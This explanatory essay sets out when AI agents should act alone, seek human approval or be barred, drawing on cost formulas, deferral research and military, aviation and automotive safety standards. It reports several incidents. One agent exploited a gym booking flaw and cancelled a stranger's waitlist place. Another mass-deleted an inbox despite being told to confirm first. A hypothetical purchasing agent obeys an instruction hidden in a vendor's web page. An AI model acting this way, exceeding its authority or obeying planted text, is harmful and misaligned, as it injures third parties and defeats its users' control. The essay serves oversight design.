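# When AI systems should not act on their own: error cost, irreversibility and scale as criteria for approval or prohibition

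## What is being decided when an AI system is allowed to act?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it read and change things outside the conversation, such as files, mailboxes, databases, booking systems and bank accounts. A person can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent with the right tools can carry out a bad idea itself. Whoever deploys an agent must therefore decide in advance which actions it may take by itself, which ones a person must approve first, and which ones it may not take at all. The decision depends mostly on what happens when the agent gets an action wrong.

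The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice about one such error on 11 August. A man asked an AI assistant to book him into gym classes. The assistant made changes in the booking system that he had not approved, reserved classes further ahead than the gym permits, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not put that customer back. The notice is based on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC News rather than on an ASD investigation.

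*Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the event to 30 April 2026. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The gym's software did not check whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's reservation. The agent found this flaw and removed the other customer while testing it.

Accounts differ on what the man had asked for. According to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security organisation, he asked whether the agent could improve his position on the list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to move him up. In the first account, the agent acted when the man only wanted an answer. In the second, he wanted it to act, but the agent chose the method, which harmed a stranger.

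### Proposing and executing

Proposing an action only describes it, while executing it changes the world. If the agent had written back that it could cancel another member's place and asked whether it should, that member would have lost nothing. The model and the flaw would have been the same, and the man would have learned just as much. Even the agent's test was an execution, because it checked whether the cancellation would work by cancelling the place.

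Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. An agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user, but it cannot delete or pay for anything itself. Stein found that action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Usage was measured by downloads, which were available for only about a fifth of the tool packages, so the percentages reflect what developers install, not how often agents act. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

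### The three possible answers

For each kind of action there are three possible answers:

- Autonomous execution: the AI system carries out the action without a person approving that particular action first.
- Approval: a person must accept the specific proposed action before the system carries it out.
- Prohibition: the system may not carry out the action at all, with or without approval. It may still advise, and a person may then act on the advice.

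Some products already offer these answers as settings. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a menu in which the user chooses "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

An AI agent can act autonomously within limits that a responsible person sets beforehand, such as a spending cap, a list of folders or a maximum number of deletions per day. This is called bounded autonomy. Software can also check each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions of the company's coding agent on several of its plans would route each action through a classifier instead of asking the user. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's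 own environment. This still counts as autonomous execution because ordinarily no person sees the particular action before it happens.

Approval requires a mechanism, not only an instruction. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in late February an OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to "confirm before acting". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. An instruction in a prompt is an input that the model may fail to follow. A person can withhold approval only if something outside the model blocks the action until that person accepts it.

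Prohibition needs the same kind of backing, and products differ in how firmly they provide it. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies", actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to run the command personally or switch to another mode. Running the command personally is consistent with a prohibition as defined above, but switching modes is not, because the agent may then carry out the prohibited action.

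### Why the unit is a kind of action in a setting

Whether a given model is safe enough to act alone has no single answer, because the same model may read a calendar in one task and move money in another. Anthropic lists four components that together determine how an agent behaves: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment in which it runs. An agent on a company laptop inside a corporate network has access to different data than the same agent on a personal phone, so the stakes differ. According to Stein, autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, not on which tools it has.

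A product is also too broad a unit for this decision. In its work on auto mode, Anthropic graded harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, a fully reversible local action, scored 0, and deleting rows from a production database scored 7. One coding agent can do both within an hour. Even identical commands can differ in harm depending on the setting. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak.

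Sorting by task is not enough either. ASD advises individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and almost anyone would put booking a gym class in that category. It also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other users or third-party services may be involved. This second recommendation fits the gym case much better, because the harm came from cancelling another user's place. Booking a class can involve viewing the timetable, reserving a place for oneself, cancelling one's own place and cancelling somebody else's. The user could reasonably have let the agent do the first two without asking him. He had no right to cancel somebody else's place, so his approval would not have made that acceptable.

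*When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* is Bird's own account of permitting an AI agent to act on his behalf inside a real system. The permission covered the whole task but didn't specify what the agent should do about actions he had not foreseen. The agent cancelled another member's place, which Bird could hardly have foreseen because he did not know the software allowed it. A list of forbidden actions would have prevented this only if someone had thought to include it, whereas a list of permitted actions, with approval required for everything else, would have stopped the cancellation even if no one had foreseen it.

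Setting rules in advance requires grouping actions into kinds. If a kind is too broad, it mixes harmless actions with harmful ones, and any single rule will be wrong for some of them. A workable kind groups actions whose errors are about equally likely, equally serious and equally easy to reverse.

Rules based on the type of action are hard to write for general-purpose tools. "Send a payment" describes a recognisable action, but "click the mouse" or "run a Python script" covers nearly everything a computer can do. According to Anthropic, a standing permission for all Python commands is in practice nearly the same as permission for any command, so auto mode sets such rules aside. Stein found that tools giving access to unconstrained environments, such as a web browser or a whole computer, made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. Rules for these tools have to be based on the effect,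 such as money leaving an account or a record being deleted, and some part of the system has to recognise that effect before it occurs.

### How much agents already do alone

The broadest measurement so far comes from Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, from the company's public programming interface, through which customers run their own agents. Anthropic's model Claude then estimated the risk of each call and the degree of human involvement.

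| Property of the tool call | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Came from an agent that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval | 80% |
| Appeared to have a human in the loop in some way | 73% |
| Appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Taken at face value, the percentages imply that about 270,000 calls in the sample had no person involved and about 8,000 were irreversible. The percentages are separate averages, so we can't tell from them how many of the irreversible calls a person saw beforehand, which would be the most useful number for deciding what needs approval. Having a human in the loop "in some way" is also a weaker condition than approval, which requires a person to accept the specific action.

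The study has several limits, most of which Anthropic states itself. It covers one provider, which also sells the agents in question. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and software is unusually easy to test and review before release. Claude produced the labels, and manual checks showed that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the researchers treat their figures for human involvement as an upper bound. The figures could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe. The researchers also could not distinguish real actions from simulated ones, so a trade in the data may never have reached a market.

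The most important limit here is that Claude judged each call separately. A call that looks harmless and reversible can be part of a harmful, irreversible sequence. The share of irreversible calls may therefore understate how often agents cause irreversible results, and we can't tell from the study by how much.

People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where the work was harder to follow. The risk scores also show that an action can be dangerous without altering anything. Retrieving and displaying patient records averaged 4.4 out of 10 for risk, compared with 3.6 for deploying bug fixes to live web applications. Reading a record doesn't change the database, but showing it to the wrong person is a disclosure that can't be undone.

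Since the study, approval of individual actions has become less common, at least in coding. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts. The change of default in August moved more sessions away from approving each action.

### The terms and a continuing example

To compare the three answers for a given kind of action, it helps to have a few quantities:

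- *p*, the error probability, is the chance that one action of this kind is wrong.
- *L*, the error cost, is the total loss that one wrong action causes, including the cost of repair and the harm to other people.
- *c*, the review cost, is the cost of having a person check one proposed action.
- *d*, the catch rate, is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. A perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 1, and real reviewers fall short of that.
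- *B*, the gain, is what AI execution of the action is worth compared with the best alternative without it. The alternative may be a person doing the work, or nobody doing it.

The product *pL* is the expected loss per action. If one action in a hundred is wrong and each error costs 300 dollars, the expected loss is 3 dollars per action, although any single action loses either nothing or 300 dollars.

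In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company's AI agent deletes 10,000 customer records a day that it judges obsolete. One deletion in 1,000 is wrong, because the customer is still active or the company still needs the file. Staff can restore a wrongly deleted record for 50 dollars within 30 days. After that, the error costs 5,000 dollars. Having a person check a proposed deletion costs 2 dollars.

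In symbols, *p* is 0.001, *c* is 2 dollars, and *L* is either 50 or 5,000 dollars, depending on when the repair takes place. The expected loss per deletion is therefore 5 cents or 5 dollars. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether it should delete records by itself. The decision also depends on the catch rate and the gain, which have no values yet.

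Four questions follow from the example.

1. What does an error cost? The answer, together with *p*, *c* and *d*, determines whether asking a person first is worth the money.
2. Can anyone undo it? Here the company can do so cheaply for 30 days. This period is the recovery window. The customer whom the agent removed from the gym's waiting list had no such window, at least as far as the agent could tell.
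3. When does someone notice it? The time between a wrong action and its discovery is the detection delay. If the company discovers a wrong deletion on day 31 instead of day 29, the same error costs a hundred times as much.
4. How often does it happen? At 10,000 deletions a day the company should expect about ten wrong ones daily, or 3,650 a year. They may be scattered accidents, or they may all come from one misread date field, in which case a single fault can remove a whole group of customers before anyone looks.

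## When does the expected cost of an error justify asking a person first?

The company in the example expects ten wrong deletions a day. It could have a person check all 10,000 deletions, but that makes sense only if the errors the person stops would have cost more than the checking. This rule follows from comparing the average cost of one action with and without approval.

1. If the system acts by itself, the expected loss is *pL*.
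2. If a person reviews the action, the company pays *c* every time. The reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong actions, and the rest still get through, so the total is *c* + (1 − *d*)*pL*.
3. Approval is cheaper when *c* + (1 − *d*)*pL* < *pL*, which simplifies to *dpL* > *c*.

While staff can still restore a deleted record, even a perfect reviewer would save only 5 cents for every 2 dollars spent. In the worst case, staff discover every error after the 30 days, and the expected loss is 5 dollars per deletion. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of the wrong deletions then saves an average of 5*d* dollars per deletion, which exceeds the 2-dollar cost of review if *d* is more than 40%. Over a day, review costs 20,000 dollars and the errors would cost 50,000 on average. After paying for review, the company would gain 25,000 dollars if the reviewer caught 90% of the errors and lose 5,000 if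 the reviewer caught 30%.

Approval also delays good actions and sometimes blocks them. Let *w* be the cost of waiting for an answer and *f* the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Each wrong rejection forfeits the gain *B*, so the full condition is *dpL* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*)*fB*. If waiting and wrong rejections each add 50 cents per deletion, the right side rises from 2 to 3 dollars and the reviewer must catch more than 60% of the errors. (If *B* is smaller than the cost of both options, the system should not execute the action at all.)

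*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or submit a question for a fee. The paper calculates the cost of waiting as the expected number of periods until a person answers, multiplied by the cost of each period. In its example, the agent should ask at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60. A failed search in this model only wastes effort. If a failed attempt can do damage, the agent has less reason to keep trying before it asks.

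### Chow's rule and the errors that reviewers leave

The same comparison appeared in pattern recognition long before AI agents. Chow (1957) treated machine character recognition as a problem of statistical inference, with weights for each type of error, for correct recognition and for rejection, where the machine declines to decide. His 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gave the optimal rule for rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this rule with a cost of 1 for an error and a cost of *c* for a rejection, where *c* may differ from case to case. The machine should reject when the probability that its best answer is correct is at most 1 − *c*.

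If an error costs *L* instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/*L*. This is the approval rule when the reviewer is perfect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for language models that must implement their own answer or escalate it to a person. In the deletion example, the agent needs to be right at least 96% of the time if errors cost 50 dollars, and 99.96% of the time if they cost 5,000. It is right 99.9% of the time, which is enough only when errors cost 50 dollars.

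Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to rejection and does not account for whether the person who takes over gets the case right. Lonkar (2026) adds the reviewer's errors to the calculation in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, which covers software that reads invoices and bank statements. Suppose a field is correct with probability *q*, and a reviewed field is still wrong with probability *r*<sub>H</sub>. Accepting the field costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *r*<sub>H</sub>*L*, so review is better when *q* < 1 − *r*<sub>H</sub> − *c*/*L*. With the worst-case deletion numbers, review is better only if *r*<sub>H</sub> is below 0.0006. Because the agent's error probability is 0.001, this is equivalent to a catch rate above 40%.

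The two versions differ once the agent's accuracy changes. With a catch rate *d*, the error rate after review is *p*(1 − *d*), which changes in proportion to the agent's error rate *p*. In Lonkar's condition, *r*<sub>H</sub> stays the same however many errors the agent makes. If the agent improves until only 1 deletion in 2,000 is wrong, an *r*<sub>H</sub> of 0.0006 means that there are more errors after review than before it. If the agent instead gets ten times worse, the same *r*<sub>H</sub> implies that the reviewer now catches 94% of the errors, which is optimistic.

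A fixed *r*<sub>H</sub> suits a reviewer who redoes the work, such as by retyping an amount from an invoice, because the reviewer can introduce new errors. A catch rate suits approval as defined here, because the reviewer can only accept or refuse the proposed action, and so may block a good deletion but cannot turn it into a bad one.

### When different errors cost different amounts

A single confidence threshold works only if every error costs about the same. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm salmon. In their illustrative main scenario, missing a warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert review costs 1.

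If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" needs review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" needs review when that chance exceeds 1/3, or about 33%. At a 10% chance of error, acting on "safe" has an expected loss of 10 units and acting on "too warm" has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 1 unit for a review. A single threshold of 1% for both would send many harmless alarms to the expert, and one of 33% would let through "safe" predictions with an expected loss of up to 33 units.

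The deletion agent has the same asymmetry. It decides whether to delete or keep each record, and wrongly keeping an obsolete one may waste only a little storage. The company shouldn't treat the two decisions the same just because the agent is equally confident in them, so it could require approval for deleting records but not for keeping them.

In the experiment, however, the more elaborate method did worse. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error from six groups of signals and applied the unequal thresholds to its estimates. The model ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but the method cost 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's confidence rule. The researchers point out that the model had only 1,195 examples from which to estimate risks near 1%. The derivation of the two thresholds still holds, but it assumes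 that the true error probability is known, so a simpler rule can perform better when that probability is poorly estimated.

The researchers also simulated reviewers who make their own decisions and are sometimes wrong. Without review, 92.7% of the final decisions were correct. Reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered this to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The classifier was right in about 93% of the cases it sent to review, so a reviewer had to do better than that to improve accuracy. The simulation did not account for the possibility that real reviewers do worse on hard cases.

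### When checking some of the actions is best

If the company can tell which deletions are more likely to be wrong, it can ask a person about only those. Suppose an automatic screen forwards 1,000 of the 10,000 daily deletions, including eight of the ten wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of those eight errors prevents a loss of 36,000 dollars a day on average and costs 2,000. The company gains 34,000 dollars a day before paying for the screen, compared with 25,000 from checking every deletion.

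But the other two wrong deletions never reach a person. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives the general formula for a similar screen, in which a language model does the second review. If a share π of the items is wrong and the screen detects a share *r* of those, then π(1 − *r*) of all items are errors that pass unreviewed, however good the second reviewer is.

Partial review can also be best when nobody can tell the actions apart, provided that errors spread. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a hypothetical case of a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page. Hidden in the page is an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. Their model for such cases is

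*T*(*a*) = *c*<sub>r</sub>(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*).

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c*<sub>r</sub> is the review cost, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action (corresponding to *pL*), and *T* is the average cost per action. The factor 1 + β*a* represents propagation, meaning that each unreviewed action does more harm as *a* rises because it may build on earlier errors that nobody caught.

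Without propagation, β is 0 and the cost changes in a straight line as *a* rises. The best choice is then to review everything or nothing, depending on whether *h* is larger than *c*<sub>r</sub>. With propagation, leaving one more action unreviewed saves *c*<sub>r</sub> but adds harm of *h*(1 + 2β*a*), which grows with *a*. It pays to reduce review until the two are equal, at

*a*\* = (*c*<sub>r</sub> − *h*)/(2β*h*).

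It is best to review everything if the formula gives a negative number, and nothing if it gives a number above 1. The table applies the model with β = 1.5, as in the book, and expresses all costs as multiples of the review cost.

| Harm *h* | Best unreviewed share *a*\* | Cost if all reviewed | Cost at *a*\* | Cost if none reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
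| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The formula reproduces the book's optima of 0.78 for its low-stakes agent and 0.08 for its medium-stakes agent. The book describes the low-stakes harm as a third of the review cost, but an exact third gives 0.67, and the published 0.78 corresponds to 0.3 times the review cost. The book also states that full autonomy is not worthwhile when harm is below the review cost, but under its own formula full autonomy is best when *h* is at or below *c*<sub>r</sub>/(1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost here.

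The table also shows that finding the exact optimum matters much less than avoiding the wrong extreme. At a harm of 0.3, reviewing 22% of the actions lowers the expected cost by only about 3% compared with reviewing none. At 0.8, the expected cost of reviewing nothing is twice that of reviewing everything. The model leaves out the reviewer's mistakes, so it overstates the benefit of review. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters for a real deployment. The model therefore explains why reviewing only some actions can be best, but a company can't use it to decide what share to review.

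### Where the error probability comes from

All of these formulas require the error probability *p*, but a company usually knows at most an average for a kind of action, and even that takes many cases to establish. Lonkar calculates that 95% confidence in an error probability below 0.001 requires about 2,995 independent, error-free cases. For expensive deletions, a perfect reviewer is worth 2 dollars unless the agent errs less than once in 2,500 times. Showing that the agent is this reliable takes 7,488 error-free cases by the same formula. For deletions that staff can restore, 74 are enough. If many of the records come from the same template, they are not independent and the company needs more of them.

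To judge a single action, a company could ask the AI system how sure it is. The answer is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the actions given 90% confidence turn out right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent write solutions to 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that each solution was correct.

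| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If an error costs three times as much as a review, an AI system should act alone only when its chance of success is at least 67%. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of its own success would meet that threshold, but its actual success rate was about half that. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2-Codex and the other two models, so the gap between estimated and actual success may have changed.

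Correcting the overall level of the confidence scores is easier than correcting their order. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical adjustment reduced the average gap between confidence and results to 1 percentage point. But the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, and that order was barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. After the correction, most solutions would get a similar score, so the company would again have to make one decision for the whole kind of action.

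DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed in how cautious they were. One was as likely to act as to escalate at an accuracy of 53%, while others still preferred to escalate when they were almost certainly right. Telling one small model that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating did little to improve its decisions unless it also reasoned at length first. Training one model to work through the cost calculation produced almost perfect decisions, as long as the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that information, the model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%.

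Training on results can also improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched whether its whole task later succeeded. In a simulated household environment, the average gap between confidence and results fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. A gap of that size may be acceptable when the threshold is 70%, but it is too large for deciding whether a deletion meets a threshold of 99.96%. For rare and expensive errors, the evidence therefore has to come from counting actual outcomes.

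### Rare losses that dominate the average

The error cost *L* is also an average, and a few extreme cases can dominate it. Suppose most wrong deletions cost 4,000 dollars, but one in 10,000 destroys a record that the company needs in a lawsuit and costs 10 million. The average is still about 5,000 dollars, so the approval rule leads to the same decision as before. But at 3,650 wrong deletions a year, the company has a 31% chance of at least one 10-million-dollar loss each year. It may not expect this, because if it has examined 1,000 past errors, there is a 90% chance that none of them was such a case, and it would then estimate *L* at 4,000 dollars.

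*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses this with a second test. An agent may proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a loss above a set size is below a limit. A small business that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million could set a strict limit, and a large insurer could set a looser one. The second test still requires someone to estimate the chance of an event that may never have happened. Neither test includes what the company might gain by waiting for more information before it takes an irreversible action.

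### When one party pays for the review and another bears the loss

*L* includes harm to other people, but whoever decides whether to require a review may count only their own losses. Suppose a wrong deletion costs the company 1,500 dollars and the customer 3,500. The company's own expected loss is 1.50 dollars per deletion, so it would not pay 2 dollars even for a perfect reviewer. With the customer's loss included, the expected loss is 5 dollars, and a good reviewer is worth the money. Like this customer, the member who lost a place on the gym's waiting list bore a loss but had no say in whether the agent should ask first.

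Economists call such a loss an externality. Darapaneni and colleagues name liability after the harm and regulation before it as the usual remedies. Liability requires someone to trace the harm to its cause, which is hard in the purchasing case because the vendor's page, the model, the agent's permissions and the monthly review all contributed. Without a record of what the agent read and did, the rival vendor could hardly prove why it lost the orders.

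The same problem exists inside an organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The worker bears the full effort of checking, while the institution bears most of the loss from a failure. In an illustrative example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Some workers therefore delegate more and check less than is best for the institution, even though they are neither careless nor wrong about the AI. For some of them, a more accurate AI system makes the institution's result worse, because they stop checking. This result is mathematical and not based on observing real workers, but it gives an organisation a reason not to let the person who would do the reviewing decide how much review is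 needed.

### Deciding with ranges instead of exact numbers

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. The objection applies to the approval rule too, and *L* and *d* are often no better known than *p*. But as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it is enough to know which side of the threshold a case is on. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

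A company can therefore work with ranges. Suppose it believes that between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200 actions are wrong, that a reviewer catches 50% to 90% of the errors, and that a review costs $1 to $4. The rule gives the following results for three kinds of deletion, using invented error costs.

| Kind of deletion | Error cost *L* | Loss that review prevents, *dpL* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record, restorable | $20–100 | $0.005–0.45 | Autonomous execution |
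| One record, not restorable | $2,000–20,000 | $0.50–90 | Undecided |
| A whole group of customers, not restorable | $100,000–1,000,000 | $25–4,500 | Approval |

The ranges are wide, but they are enough to decide two of the three cases. In the third, single records that staff can't restore, requiring approval unnecessarily would waste at most 3.50 dollars per deletion, while omitting it could cost up to 89 dollars. Approval is therefore the safer choice until better data narrow the range. Checking a few thousand deletions would provide such data on *p*.

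This works only if the company can defend the upper end of each range. Nobody can credibly set an upper limit on some losses, such as a death or the exposure of an informant's identity. Lonkar recommends using monetary estimates only where evidence supports them. Otherwise, Lonkar recommends sorting errors into severity classes and separately limiting how often critical errors may occur, so that good results on harmless actions can't offset critical errors.

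## How do safety-critical industries decide what a machine may do, and can AI meet their tests?

Severity classes come from industries in which a faulty machine can kill people, such as defence, aviation, chemicals and car making. Engineers there usually assign each possible accident to a class instead of putting a price on it. The class determines how rare the accident has to be, how thoroughly they must test the machine, or who must sign off on the remaining risk.

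### Severity and probability in a military standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out such a scheme for weapons, vehicles and other defence systems. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a version amended in September 2023 as current. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) describes the amendment as part of the Pentagon's work on reducing harm to civilians. A working group later found 62 gaps in the standard, but a full revision still needed the group's recommendation and a council's approval.

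The 2012 text has four severity classes. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could cause the loss of a working day or cost at least $100,000, and anything less severe is negligible. The matrix below combines these classes with probability levels. The numerical limits for the probability levels are examples from an appendix.

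| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

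The matrix has no "forbidden" category. An official with enough authority may accept even a High risk if a representative of the users agrees first. A catastrophic hazard never falls below Medium unless the designers eliminate it.

The result also depends on what counts as one accident. In the deletion example, a wrong deletion that staff discover too late costs 5,000 dollars, which is negligible on this scale. At 1 error in 1,000 deletions, the risk of a single deletion is Low. Over a day, at least one such error is almost certain, so the risk is Medium. If the company treats a year's 3,650 errors as one accident costing about 18 million dollars, the risk is High. The standard allows all three readings because it defines an accident as an event or a series of events. It requires engineers to document the numerical definitions of probability they use, and a company with an AI agent could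 usefully do the same.

### Software, where control replaces probability

For software, engineers supplement this matrix by combining severity with the degree of control the software has over dangerous equipment. They do this because the standard treats the failure probability of a single software function as difficult to determine at best. The standard also rules out estimating that probability from historical data. Most software is specific to one application, so its reliability can't be estimated the way a pump's or a valve's can.

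| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls the equipment with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls it, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: issues commands that another party must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
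| 4. Influential: informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The numbers in the cells are levels of rigour, and 1 is the strictest. At level 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At level 2 they don't have to analyse the code, and at level 3 they don't have to analyse the design either. Level 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and level 5 requires nothing further.

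Software that could cause a catastrophe before anyone can stop it therefore needs the strictest treatment, however reliable its makers believe it is. Approval resembles category 3, because someone else has to complete the command. But category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards, so a confirmation button alone would not qualify. Even with those safeguards, approval lowers the rigour required for a catastrophic hazard by only one level.

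Under this scheme, software that only advises an operator can also count as semi-autonomous. It does if it displays safety information that the operator must act on at once, and a fault in the software would let an accident happen. The operator formally makes the decision but has time only to follow the display.

Level 1 is hard to apply to a language model. Engineers can read the program that runs the model, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand, so analysing the code line by line would reveal little about when the agent will delete the wrong record. If a project skips the tasks the standard requires at level 1, engineers must record a High risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the tasks or formally seek acceptance of that risk. A catastrophic action under an AI system's autonomous control would therefore probably become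 a risk that a named official has to accept.

### Failure rates in aviation, industrial plants and cars

Civil aviation sets a numerical limit on *catastrophic* failures in large passenger aircraft. They must be "extremely improbable", which *AC 25.1309-1*, a reference article on the rule, gives as an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an extremely improbable failure as one that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type.

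The figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours, came from failures in aircraft systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies this requirement even to most structural parts of aircraft systems that meet the rules on fatigue and damage. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added a limit on catastrophes caused by two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

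IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industrial plants, defines four safety integrity levels for safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The required level depends on how much risk the function has to remove. If the function has to act only rarely, level 1 allows it to fail in fewer than 1 in 10 cases and level 4 in fewer than 1 in 10,000. For functions that work continuously, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 and one in 100 million hours at level 4.

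ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, rates each hazard on three scales:

- Severity, from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening ones.
- Exposure, from E1 for very rare driving situations to E4 for situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability, from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

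The sum of the three numbers effectively determines the class. A total of 10 gives the strictest class, ASIL D, and 9, 8 and 7 give classes C, B and A. A life-threatening fault in a common situation is in class B if nearly every driver can control it (3 + 4 + 1 = 8). If the car has no driver who could react, the same fault is in class D (3 + 4 + 3 = 10). For class D, the standard's target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. As in the military scheme, removing the person raises the requirements even though the fault is no more likely.

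LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, find that the risk levels in the car industry's standard and the military's do not directly align, though they consider many of the car industry's safety analyses useful for military vehicles.

### Tolerable and intolerable risk

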